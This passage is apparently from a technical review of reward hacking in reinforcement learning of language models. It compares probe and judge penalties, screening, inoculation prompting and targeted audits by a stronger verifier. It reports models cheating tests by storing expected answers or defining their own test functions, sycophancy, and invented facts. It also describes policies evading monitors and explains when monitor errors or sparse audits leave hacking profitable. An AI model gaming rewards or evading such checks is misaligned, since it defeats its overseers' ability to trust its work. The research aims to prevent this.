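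The penalty also reduced cheating on programming tasks outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model a few test cases for each problem and measured how many of its passing solutions cheated, for example by storing the expected answers. As the training penalty increased, this share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. But the original model had cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions before this training, so training still increased cheating on HumanEval even with the penalty.

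Even with the largest of these penalties, a hack earns a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure does. That penalty may have been enough because the model could learn to solve most of the puzzles. In a related run, its true success rate reached about 78%, so an honest attempt earned about 0.78 on average.

A penalty this small is riskier when honest attempts rarely succeed. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, studied this case with a graded penalty,

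$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the monitor is right about everything, a hack earns $1 - \lambda$ and an honest failure earns 0. The hack ranks below the failure only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

GRPO makes this threshold especially sharp because it rescales the rewards within each group. When one attempt in eight is a hack and the other seven are honest failures, the hack's advantage is +2.65 without a penalty. It is still +2.65 at $\lambda = 0.5$, so removing half the reward has no effect. At $\lambda = 2$, the advantage is −2.65.

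Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with tests it could read but not change. They defined a hack as code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. The prompt explicitly allowed this because the model cheated in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. Their results therefore concern how well penalties suppress cheating, not how often models cheat without explicit permission.

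They compared two probes as monitors. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. HackTrace uses the activations that the model produces while writing its code. For the "self-report" probe, the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" are added after the finished code, and the probe uses the model's activations at the end of that exchange.

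The table shows the percentage of passing solutions to separate test problems that were hacks, averaged over checkpoints in the first 120 training steps. The last column shows honest passes as a percentage of all attempts, which was about 8% without a penalty. In the mixed runs, some training problems had a test that required a wrong answer, so only a hack could pass.

| Training problems | $\lambda$ | No penalty | HackTrace | Self-report probe | Honest passes with HackTrace |
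|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.6% | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixed | 1 | 81.6% | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 10 | 81.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% |
| Solvable | 2 | 85.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% |
| Solvable | 10 | 85.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% |

In all settings, including one with a weaker KL penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5% with HackTrace at a $\lambda$ of 2 or 10. At $\lambda = 1$, it was still 30% with HackTrace and 39% with the self-report probe.

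The threshold is somewhat higher than 1 for real monitors, because they don't score every passing hack 1 and every failed attempt 0. At $\lambda = 1$, HackTrace's average score was 0.89 for passing hacks and 0.05 for failed attempts, so passing hacks earned an average of 0.11 and failed attempts −0.05. With those scores, $\lambda$ would have to exceed $1/(0.89 - 0.05)$, or about 1.2, for a passing hack to earn less than a failed attempt. The self-report probe separated the two less clearly, with scores of 0.67 and 0.13, so its threshold would be about 1.9.

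Longer training widened the difference between the monitors at $\lambda = 1$. Over steps 260 to 360, cheating disappeared with HackTrace but made up 51% of passing solutions with the self-report probe. A penalty close to the threshold can evidently work, but whether it does depends heavily on the monitor. At $\lambda = 0.5$, HackTrace did worse than the self-report probe, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why.

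### Missed hacks and false alarms

Wong and colleagues got much worse results with monitors that they had not tailored to the loophole. They tried a probe trained on other examples of deception, and a large language model that judged each answer from a general description of reward hacking. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking. In an earlier benchmark by the same team, however, a probe penalty nearly eliminated the hacking, according to Jiang and colleagues.

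A short calculation helps to explain the failures. Suppose a monitor flags a share $d$ of hacks and a share $f$ of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability $s$. Let the penalty be $w$ times the reward for passing the tests. Leaving out the 0.5 for code that compiles, and counting the reward for passing as 1, a hack earns $1 - wd$ on average and an honest attempt earns $s - wf$. Honesty pays better when

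$$w(d - f) > 1 - s.$$

The right-hand side is hacking's advantage before any penalty. On the left-hand side, false alarms reduce deterrence as much as missed hacks do, for the same reason that wrongful accusations weakened Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's audits.

The table applies this to the LeetCode environment, where honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began. The first row is a monitor that Wong and colleagues simulated by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random. The other rows use their probe's error rates on held-out examples.

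| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Penalty | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 3 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Probe, double penalty | 51% | 9.6% | 6 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

With the ordinary penalty, hacking earns more reward than honesty even if the policy learns nothing about the probe. This fits what Wong and colleagues observed in training, where the model first exploited errors the probe already had.

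The averages can still be misleading, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. On a problem the model never solves, $s$ is zero, so $w(d-f)$ has to exceed 1. No monitor can meet this condition if the penalty is only as large as the reward for passing. This matters less when training includes easier problems. Wong and colleagues compared training sets on which the model initially solved 20% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, all runs on the harder set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easier set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later on average. Training on the easier set for twice as long made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

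A large enough penalty $w$ lets any monitor with $d$ greater than $f$ satisfy the condition, but it can also make the reward for honest work negative. At $\lambda = 10$, a difference of 0.1 between two monitor scores changes the reward as much as passing the tests does. In Jiang and colleagues' runs on solvable problems, the self-report probe's penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99 late in the first 120 steps. The reward for passing was only 1, so these solutions received a negative total reward on average.

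As training continued, the model wrote code less often. The share of test attempts with no solution rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360, while honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. There was no cheating at step 360, so a developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have called the penalty a complete success. With HackTrace, which deducted an average of just 0.05 from honest solutions, honest passes were still at 21.8% at step 360.

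The self-report method's failure was avoidable. The labels used to train its probe had counted many failed attempts to cheat as honest. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the probe on corrected labels, honest passes averaged 26% over steps 260 to 360, with almost no cheating. They also tried ignoring scores below 0.5, which removes most small penalties on honest code. With the original probe, this raised honest passes from about 6% to 17%, but cheating rose to about 5% of passing solutions.

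*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes adjusting the penalty weight $\lambda$ during training instead of fixing it in advance. The weight increases when estimated hacking exceeds a ceiling and decreases when hacking is under control. This could avoid penalizing honest work with an unnecessarily large $\lambda$. But because the adjustment relies on an estimate, a policy that causes hacking to be underestimated would also reduce its own penalty.

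### Discarding flagged outputs or permitting the hack

A trainer can discard flagged outputs instead of penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Discarded hacks have no effect on the policy, but any hack the monitor misses keeps its full reward. Screening therefore slows the spread of a hack without removing the incentive to use it. If a probe catches half the hacks, the other half still receive a reward of 3.5 each, and training reinforces them.

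False alarms do less harm under screening than under a penalty, because the trainer discards an honest answer instead of punishing it, so the trainer can use a much more sensitive monitor. Wong and colleagues show this in a medical environment where patients ask questions and sometimes suggest a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns 1, but agreeing with the patient's mistake earns 0.5, so the model learns to be sycophantic. Their ordinary probe penalty did not reduce the sycophancy. They then switched to screening, added easier questions and lowered the probe's threshold, so that it flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers in a held-out test. The hacking rate fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points.

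The same changes did not help everywhere. In the LeetCode environment, screening with a language model as judge was no better than penalising. In a third environment, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward favoured detail so strongly that the model learned to invent facts. The improved probe reduced hacking there by 9 points. It had caught 68% of hacks in advance testing but only about 30% of those that appeared in training. A stronger judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking by 86 points.

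Inoculation prompting instead tells the model during training that it may use the loophole. The trainer removes this permission before deployment, hoping that the model has learned to hack only when permitted. When Khalifa and colleagues tested this in Countdown-Code, their models hacked nearly every time during training and almost never after the permission was removed. The method doesn't need a monitor, but the models got less practice at the real task. Their true success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered, while models trained with penalties continued to improve.

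Forbidding the hack in the prompt stopped most of the hacking but was worse for performance. The model's true success rate fell to zero under the stricter wording and settled at about 40% under the milder wording.

In Countdown-Code, filtering the hacks out of the o4-mini solutions before the model imitated them kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning and gave the highest true success rate of any method, about 78%. Filtering makes the hack harder for the policy to find instead of penalising it. Someone has to check the demonstrations for correctness, but only once, whereas a penalty requires a detector for every output during training. Detection is easy in Countdown-Code because the detector only has to compare files. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where it is feasible and penalties elsewhere. However, they compared these methods on a single model, and filtering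 can't remove a hack that the policy discovers for itself.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

The most serious objection to penalising detected gaming is that it rewards undetected gaming as much as honesty. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising gaming visible in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the gaming and lead the model to hide it.

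One reply is that a policy can learn to evade a monitor only if the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. The simulated monitors made mistakes at random, so the policy had no pattern to learn. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Wong and colleagues conclude that developers should test how well a monitor withstands optimisation, not just its initial accuracy.

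More capable judges seem to help. Four language models had similar accuracy as judges before training, but the stronger ones lost less accuracy as the policy adapted. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

It is less clear whether monitoring internal activations prevents concealment. Jiang and colleagues based a penalty on a simple classifier that used only the words in the code. At first, the classifier had a 96% chance of scoring a random hack above a random honest solution. By step 240 this had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing, and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions in training. When HackTrace supplied the penalty instead, the same measure stayed between 89% and 98% over 360 steps.

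Wong and colleagues found that ordinary reward penalties also shifted the model's activations so that the probe scored its hacks lower, even though such a penalty gives the policy only a number. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a penalty placed directly in the training loss. Gradients then pass back through the monitor and indicate how to change the policy's activations to lower the monitor's score.

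Differences in training data may help explain why the two groups' results differ. Jiang and colleagues trained HackTrace on the same model's attempts at the same kind of problem, while Wong and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on unrelated examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues instead trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in their own environment, it prevented hacking in repeats of those runs and suppressed it in new ones. The model's activations still shifted in the new runs, so some evasion was developing even while hacking stayed low. Developers also can't train such a probe until they have seen the hack. When Jiang and colleagues applied HackTrace to a different coding environment without retraining it, one version still distinguished hacks well, but their preferred version did little better than chance.

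Wong and colleagues found that penalties that made up a larger share of the total reward suppressed more hacking but also shifted the model's activations further. When a graded penalty was given double weight, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Screening with a probe avoided the shift, although the model could still exploit hacks that the probe had always missed. Developers can also retrain the monitor as the policy changes, or send a sample of outputs to a stronger checker.

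A developer can look for concealment by keeping a second monitor out of training and comparing its judgements with those of the first. This works best if the two monitors are of different kinds. HackTrace flagged 96% of the hacks from the runs in which the policy had learned to fool the word-based classifier. But when a policy learned to fool one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

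## Audits by a stronger checker on a limited budget

A monitor looks for signs of gaming, and a policy can learn to avoid producing them. An audit relies less on such signs because it sends the output to a more reliable check, such as a full test suite or an expert's review. These checks usually cost too much to run on every output, so a developer has to decide which outputs to audit and what to do about the hacks the audits find.

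### Why the training record cannot expose hacks

Moya, Thornley and Lin ask in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* whether a developer could instead find the hacks by studying the training record. They assume the record contains every task, answer and score, and the policy's parameters at every step. The verifier accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's scores.

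Two worlds can have the same verifier but differ in whether the answers it accepts are all correct or include some hacks. If the same training run starts in both worlds with the same random choices, the policy writes the same first answer, the verifier gives it the same score, and the parameters change in the same way. Every later step also matches, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that uses only the record will raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither, and its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

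Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't reveal which ones. Suppose the verifier accepts both repaired code and broken code with a rewritten test. The record would be the same whether the designer wanted the repairs or the rewritten tests, so a guess about whether any accepted answer is a hack would be right in one case and wrong in the other. Automatic corrections based on the record fail for the same reason, because a change that makes hacks rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other.

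Anyone who knows what the company wants can see that the mirror-image world is absurd, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. The result rules out only guarantees that hold for every possible labelling of the accepted answers. A developer who can exclude some labellings may do better, and the probes that detect `run_tests()` hacks rely on examples that people have labelled. An audit adds the same kind of knowledge by establishing whether one accepted answer is correct, which excludes every labelling that disagrees.

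### Steering training with audit labels

Moya and colleagues use these labels to change the direction of training. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer, $p_H$ the probability that it gives a hack, and $p = p_G + p_H$ the probability that the verifier accepts its answer. Ordinary training moves the parameters along $g$, the gradient of $p$. The audits provide an estimate of $h$, the gradient of $p_H$.

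Moving against $h$ makes hacks rarer. But the same parameters produce correct answers, so these may become rarer too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and add the correction

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g^\top h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

to the ordinary update, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The correction is at right angles to $g$, so it has no immediate effect on the acceptance rate. Any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

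For example, suppose the next ordinary update would raise the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points and the share of hacks by 3. With a correction that moves 4 points from hacks to correct answers, correct answers would instead rise by 10 points and hacks would fall by 1. If the correction moved only 2 points, hacks would still become more common. The correction has no effect if $h$ points in exactly the same direction as $g$, because the subtraction then leaves nothing.

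The developer can estimate $h$ by auditing a random sample of the accepted answers. If each answer has a 25% chance of being audited, the developer counts each hack found four times to make up for hacks in the unaudited answers. The estimate is right on average, but it becomes noisier as audits become rarer.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a model with half a billion parameters, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning but the right last two digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers.

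After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct. With audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were. A quarter was probably enough because every hack involved the same copying, so making one less likely made the others less likely too. The audits were also always right, as the theory assumes.

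### What a caught hack should earn

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler way of using audits, which changes only the rewards of caught hacks and nothing else in training. It used the LeetCode and Countdown-Code environments, where a strong verifier can check any answer that passes the weak one.

In LeetCode, an answer that passes gets a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure gets 0.5. The table covers a group of 16 answers to one problem, four of them hacks and twelve failures. It shows the advantages after an audit of all four hacks, for different rewards. The standard deviation uses a divisor of 15 instead of 16, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

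| Reward for a caught hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no correction) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 2.0 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |
| −11.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

When the strong verifier catches a hack, a reward of −2.5 pushes the model away from hacking. Giving the hack 0.5, like any other failure, only removes the push towards hacking, because all 16 answers then have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

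Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty. If $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing, a caught hack earns

$$c = 2b - a,$$

which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. The exact value matters less when training divides by the standard deviation, because any reward below 0.5 then reverses the advantages in this group. One run with a reward of −0.25 also eliminated the hacking.

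To compare the two rewards in training, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Hacks made up 46.4% of answers in the last ten steps when caught hacks earned 0.5, but only 0.04% when they earned −2.5. The run with the −2.5 reward also used about half as many strong checks. With the 0.5 reward, the audited groups had no influence on training, while hacks in the other groups still earned full reward. As hacking spread, over 80% of hacks were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 answers passed, and the eight groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than eight chosen at random.

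Some developers use the milder penalty. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training a coding agent with a grader that compares all the attempts at a task. If the grader confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or external answer, that attempt gets a reward of zero, the same as a failure. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses the same rule. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a negative reward might work better, but Li and colleagues did not test systems that, like these two, also shift credit towards the better passing solutions.

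### The break-even rate for random audits

How many answers would a developer have to audit if it chose them at random? Li and colleagues don't derive a break-even rate, but one follows from the rewards. If each pass has a probability $p$ of an audit, a hack earns $(1-p)a + pc$ on average. This is less than the failure reward $b$ when

$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

With the reflected penalty, $a - c$ is twice $a - b$, so the break-even rate is 50%. If a caught hack earns the same as a failure, the break-even rate is 100%, and even a full audit only makes hacking no better than failing. Lowering the reward for a caught hack to −11.5 would reduce the rate to 20%, and lowering it to −26.5 would reduce it to 10%. This is Becker's trade-off between the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment.

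Gaming the tests should be compared with failing honestly, even though honest attempts sometimes succeed, because in LeetCode the model can try to solve the problem and also define its own `run_tests()`. If its code works, the strong verifier counts the answer as correct, and defining the function doesn't lower the reward. If the code doesn't work, defining the function replaces a certain reward of 0.5 with 3.5 if it goes uncaught or −2.5 if an audit catches it. This raises the average reward unless audits catch it more than half the time.

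Li and colleagues audited a third of the passes, well below the break-even rate. The LeetCode runs in the table started from a model that already hacked in 24.2% of its answers, and continued for another 40 steps. The figures are percentages of all answers in the last ten steps, and the ranges cover three runs.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks | Answers that define their own tests | Correct answers |
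|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 98.3% | 37.0% |
| A third, single answers at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% | 29.1–40.4% |
| A third, whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% | 32.6–43.4% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 34.2–41.8% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% | 32.5–40.8% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% | 0–0.1% | 35.2–43.9% |

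The random audits failed, as the calculation predicts. The results of the full audits also match the calculation. With a reward of 0.5, the full audits are exactly at the break-even rate, and results varied widely between runs. With a reward of −2.5, they are far above that rate, and hacking disappeared.

Under random audits, most answers defined their own tests, yet the share of correct answers was similar to that under targeted audits. The models still solved problems, but they had learned to include their own tests as insurance in case a solution was wrong.

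However, the calculation can't explain how targeted audits of a third of the passes could succeed. It assumes every hack is equally advantageous and leaves out the other answers in the group, which affect how strongly training reinforces each hack.

### Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first

If $k$ of the $K$ answers in a group pass and the rest are ordinary failures, each pass has an advantage of

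$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

In a group of 16 answers, the normalized advantage is 3.75 for a single passing answer, 1.68 for each of four and 0.56 for each of twelve. A hack therefore gains most when few other answers pass. Groups with few passes also tend to contain a higher proportion of hacks, because they come from problems that are difficult for the model.

Li and colleagues rank the groups by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the one with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Suppose five groups have 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 passes, and the budget is 30% of the 30 passes, or nine checks. The developer audits the first two groups, which uses five checks. The third group has five passes but only four checks remain, so the developer audits it with a probability of four fifths, which uses four checks on average.

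A smaller example shows why the order matters. Suppose three groups have 2, 4 and 12 passes, and the developer can run only six checks. Every pass in the first two groups is a hack, but only two of the twelve in the third are. The last two columns give the sum of the hacks' advantages.

| Passes | Hacks among them | Sum without an audit | Sum after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +5.1 | −5.1 |
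| 4 | 4 | +6.7 | −6.7 |
| 12 | 2 | +1.1 | −4.1 |

Without audits, the three sums add up to +12.9. Auditing each group with a probability of one third also takes six checks on average and lowers the expected total to about +3.3, so training still reinforces hacking overall. Using the six checks on the first two groups lowers the total to −10.7. Each check lowers the total by 5.1 in the group with two passes, but by only about 0.4 in the group with twelve.

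Li and colleagues prove that their order gives the lowest possible total if the value of a check never rises with the number of passes. The proof covers rules that audit whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward. The argument is the same as for filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods, where the best method is to start with those that have the highest value per unit of weight. In 144 comparisons using samples from the two environments, the order was the best available in 123 and extremely close to the best in the others.

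Equal audit rates were best for the housing agency in Estornell and colleagues' work because every successful lie brought the same gain. GRPO reinforces some hacks much more than others, so equal audit rates would waste checks on hacks that it barely reinforces.

In the LeetCode runs, this targeting removed hacking within about ten steps. During the first five steps, 55–63% of the targeted checks found a hack, compared with 44–46% when Li and colleagues chose groups at random. The targeted runs also needed about half as many checks in total, because their budget was a fraction of the passes and there were fewer passes as hacks disappeared.

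In a group where all 16 answers pass, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't reinforce or discourage any hacks in the group. The targeting also puts such groups last in line for audits, so a hack that already worked on nearly every attempt could survive for some time. Li and colleagues' runs may have avoided this problem because hacking collapsed before it could spread to groups with many passes.

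### When a smaller budget stops working

With a budget of 20% of passes, targeted audits still brought hacking below 0.3% in both runs, using about three fifths as many checks as the 33% budget. With a 10% budget, hacking ended at 40% and 45% in the two runs, because the audited groups were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of hacks elsewhere.

Removing hacking may also take more audits if a developer waits until it is established. The successful runs started from step 80 of a run without audits. In a pilot that started from step 120, targeted audits of 20% of passes still left hacking at 31%, though one pilot is weak evidence.

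Li and colleagues could often predict before training whether a budget would be enough. They added up the hacks' advantages on about 1,000 tasks at the starting checkpoint, as in the example with three groups. If the total after audits was negative, they expected hacking to end below 2%, and if it was positive, at 10% or more. This was right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they recorded in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the two thresholds.

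A more negative total did not always mean a better result. In the pilot from step 120, Li and colleagues also tried a rule that could audit part of a group and was designed to lower the total directly. It lowered the total further, but hacking ended at 48% instead of 31%. They could not identify the cause.

### Why a heavier penalty cannot replace audits

Normalisation largely prevents a developer with a small budget from compensating by punishing each caught hack more severely, although the break-even formula allows it. In the group with four hacks and twelve failures, a caught hack has the same advantage at −11.5 as at −2.5. If the developer audits such groups at random, it therefore needs to audit more than half of them, however severe the penalty.

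The experiments support this. With a reward of −11.5 and an audit rate of 40%, twice the break-even rate from the simple formula, random audits of whole groups failed to suppress hacking in either run. Random audits of single answers eliminated most of the hacking in one run and left it at 13.7% in the other.

Single-answer audits do better here because a heavy penalty on one hack also affects the rest of its group. If an audit catches one of the four hacks and gives it −11.5, that hack's advantage is −3.50 and the advantage of the other three falls from +1.68 to +0.95. But in a group of 16, no penalty can lower an advantage below −3.75, and the uncaught hacks keep an advantage of at least about +0.25 however large the penalty is.

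At low audit rates, audits miss every hack in most groups. If each pass has a 1% chance of an audit, a group with four hacks has about a 96% chance that none is caught. The sum of the hacks' advantages is +6.7 without audits and still averages about +6.3 with an unlimited penalty, so Becker's policy of rare, severe punishment has almost no effect here.

Severe penalties also weaken the signal from honest work. Suppose a group contains two hacks, two correct answers and twelve failures, and an audit catches both hacks. Lowering the hacks' reward from −2.5 to −11.5 lowers their advantage only from −1.94 to −2.49. But it also shrinks the gap in advantage between a correct answer and a failure from 1.94 to 0.69, so the model learns less about how to solve the problem.

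Li and colleagues tried the heavier penalty with targeted audits of 10% of passes. Hacking fell to about 2% in the middle of the run, rose to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten more steps of training. They then multiplied the ordinary reflected penalty's effect on the advantages by 3.1 after normalisation. With the same 10% budget, hacking fell to 0.04%. Rare audits can therefore have a large effect if the developer scales the advantages instead of the rewards.

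### Unbiased estimates of a full audit

Scaling a correction to make up for missing audits is a standard idea in statistics. If an inspector checks each item with probability $p$, dividing each correction by $p$ makes the average match a full inspection. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8. At an audit rate of 28%, a caught hack must then earn

$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} = -5.94,$$

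which makes the average reward of a hack −0.8, as if audits had caught them all. This works on average if training only subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation spoils it, because the large penalty meets the same limit as before.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman avoid that limit in their October 2026 blog post *Audit the group, not the patch*, which Li and colleagues describe and test. They correct the advantages after normalisation. If $A^w$ is an answer's advantage under the weak verifier and $A^s$ its advantage after a full audit of the group, and the developer audits the group with probability $q$, the corrected advantage in an audited group is

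$$A^w + \frac{A^s - A^w}{q}.$$

Unaudited groups keep $A^w$. In the group with four hacks, each hack has an $A^w$ of 1.68 and an $A^s$ of −1.68. At $q = 1/3$, each hack gets about −8.4 if the developer audits the group and +1.68 if not. The expected value is −1.68, which matches $A^s$, but any single update is either much too negative or in the wrong direction.

Sakib and colleagues measured how noisy such estimates are on recorded attempts by coding agents, without any training. To reduce the noise, they directed more audits to groups with many passes, the opposite of Li and colleagues' order. Sakib and colleagues were trying to estimate the full audit accurately on fixed data, while Li and colleagues were trying to stop a policy from learning to hack.

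Li and colleagues compared the methods in Countdown-Code, starting from a model with a 25.4% hack rate. The table shows results from the last ten steps of one run per method. Every run used the reflected penalty or its unbiased equivalent.

| Method | Hacks | Correct answers | Strong checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
| Random whole groups | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
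| Scaled penalty, mean subtracted only | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Scaled penalty, with normalisation | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Sakib and colleagues' correction, uniform audits | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Same correction, more audits where few pass | 0.3% | 44.7% | 1,498 |
| Adapted version of Moya and colleagues' correction | 64.8% | 18.1% | 2,006 |
| Full audit | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |

Both unbiased methods stopped most of the hacking but reduced accuracy. Over three runs, accuracy on new problems was 6–12 percentage points higher with targeted audits than with the scaled penalty, and 8–11.5 points higher than with Sakib and colleagues' correction with uniform audits. Part of the gap with the scaled penalty came from answers cut off at the length limit, but targeted audits also had higher accuracy among completed answers.

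A full audit came within about two points of targeted audits on new problems, although it used 3.6 times as many checks. Since the unbiased correction matches a full audit on average, the loss in accuracy must come from noise or from the choice of groups to audit. Giving more audits to groups with few passes recovered 6.8 points in one run. Li and colleagues chose those audit rates using 5,250 additional checks by the stronger checker, which the table leaves out, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is.

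Moya and colleagues' correction worked well in the digit task but failed here. The original version destroyed the policy in a single step, so Li and colleagues had to adapt it to the optimiser, and its guarantees no longer apply. The weak reward still reinforced every hack at every step, and the correction wasn't strong enough to compensate. Hacking ended at 64.8% with the projection and 15.2% without it. The correction from audits evidently needs testing in each new setting, even if it points in the right direction on average.

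Targeted audits don't need normalisation. In three runs without it, they also suppressed hacking and training accuracy ended 4–11 points higher, though the model wrote longer answers and needed slightly more checks.

### When the strong verifier is expensive or wrong

All of Li and colleagues' training runs used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and lasted 40 steps, so hacking might return in longer training. The runs also began after hacking had taken hold. Nobody knows yet whether the same budgets would prevent hacking from starting, or would work on larger models that can find more varied hacks.

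The strong verifiers in both environments were programs that ran quickly, and Li and colleagues limited their use only for the experiment. In practice, a strong verifier might be a team of engineers or an AI agent that spends an hour on each answer. *TestJack* (2026) offers a way to check coding benchmark results with fewer audits. An agent audits a randomly chosen solution and writes new tests to expose its faults. The system then runs those tests on all other solutions to the same task, which takes far less work than another audit. If 60 faulty solutions share five defects, about five audits could be enough to reject them all. GRPO also produces many attempts at each task, so the idea might transfer to training, but *TestJack* doesn't test this.

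Li and colleagues assume that the strong verifier is always right. If it recognises a share $d$ of hacks, the break-even rate for random audits under the reflected penalty rises from one half to $1/(2d)$. A verifier that recognises 80% of hacks would need to check more than 62.5% of passes, and one that recognises fewer than half could not make hacking unprofitable even by checking every pass. Olken's road inspectors had this problem because they could rarely prove theft.

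Wrongly rejecting correct answers could do particular harm under targeted audits, which check the groups with the fewest passes first and so send the model's rare successes to the strong verifier. When only one answer in 16 passes and it is correct, its advantage is +3.75, because the model has solved a problem it usually fails. If the strong verifier wrongly flags that answer as a hack, the reflected penalty changes the advantage to −3.75. False alarms would therefore penalize the answers the model could learn most from.

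As with monitors, consistent errors by the strong verifier would be worse than random ones, because training would move the policy towards the hacks that the verifier always misses.

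## Auditors and reward models trained against the policy

A check can lose most of its value during training even if nobody changes it. Suppose 90% of a coding model's hacks rewrite the test file and the other 10% store the expected answers. A monitor that catches every rewritten file but no stored answers detects 90% of the hacks at first. If each round of training halves the number of rewritten files and doubles the number of stored answers, the monitor detects 69% of hacks after one round, 36% after two and 12% after three.

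*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes the same decline in models that check a solution step by step. A checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes becomes less effective as the solver improves and makes errors that are harder to spot. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that training a policy against a verifier changes the data the verifier later receives.

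A developer can respond by training the overseer too. A hack then earns reward only until the overseer learns to recognise it, and then the policy has to find another. This stops the cost $C$ in the inequality $G - C < H$ from falling as the policy learns where the checks are weak.

### An auditor that practises against a hacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train an auditor before the real training starts, by giving it an opponent. Both work with a reward model $R$ that stays fixed. The auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and outputs $A(x,y)$, the estimated probability that an answer is genuine. The opponent, called the hacker, is a language model trained to maximise

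$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)\big] - \beta_H\,\text{KL}(\text{hacker}\,\|\,\text{starting model}).$$

The hacker's objective rewards a high score and penalizes answers that look suspicious to the auditor. With $\lambda_A = 0.5$, the penalty is about 0.05 for an answer the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine and about 2.3 for one it rates 1% likely. The KL term keeps the hacker's text plausible.

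The auditor learns from examples of genuine answers, which are ones people preferred, and exploitative answers. The hacker's outputs can't all serve as exploitative examples, because some are good. Beigi and colleagues therefore estimate a rough direction of improvement from how the reward model's activations differ between the preferred and rejected answers to each question. They treat a hacker's answer as exploitative if it outscores the preferred answer without moving in that direction.

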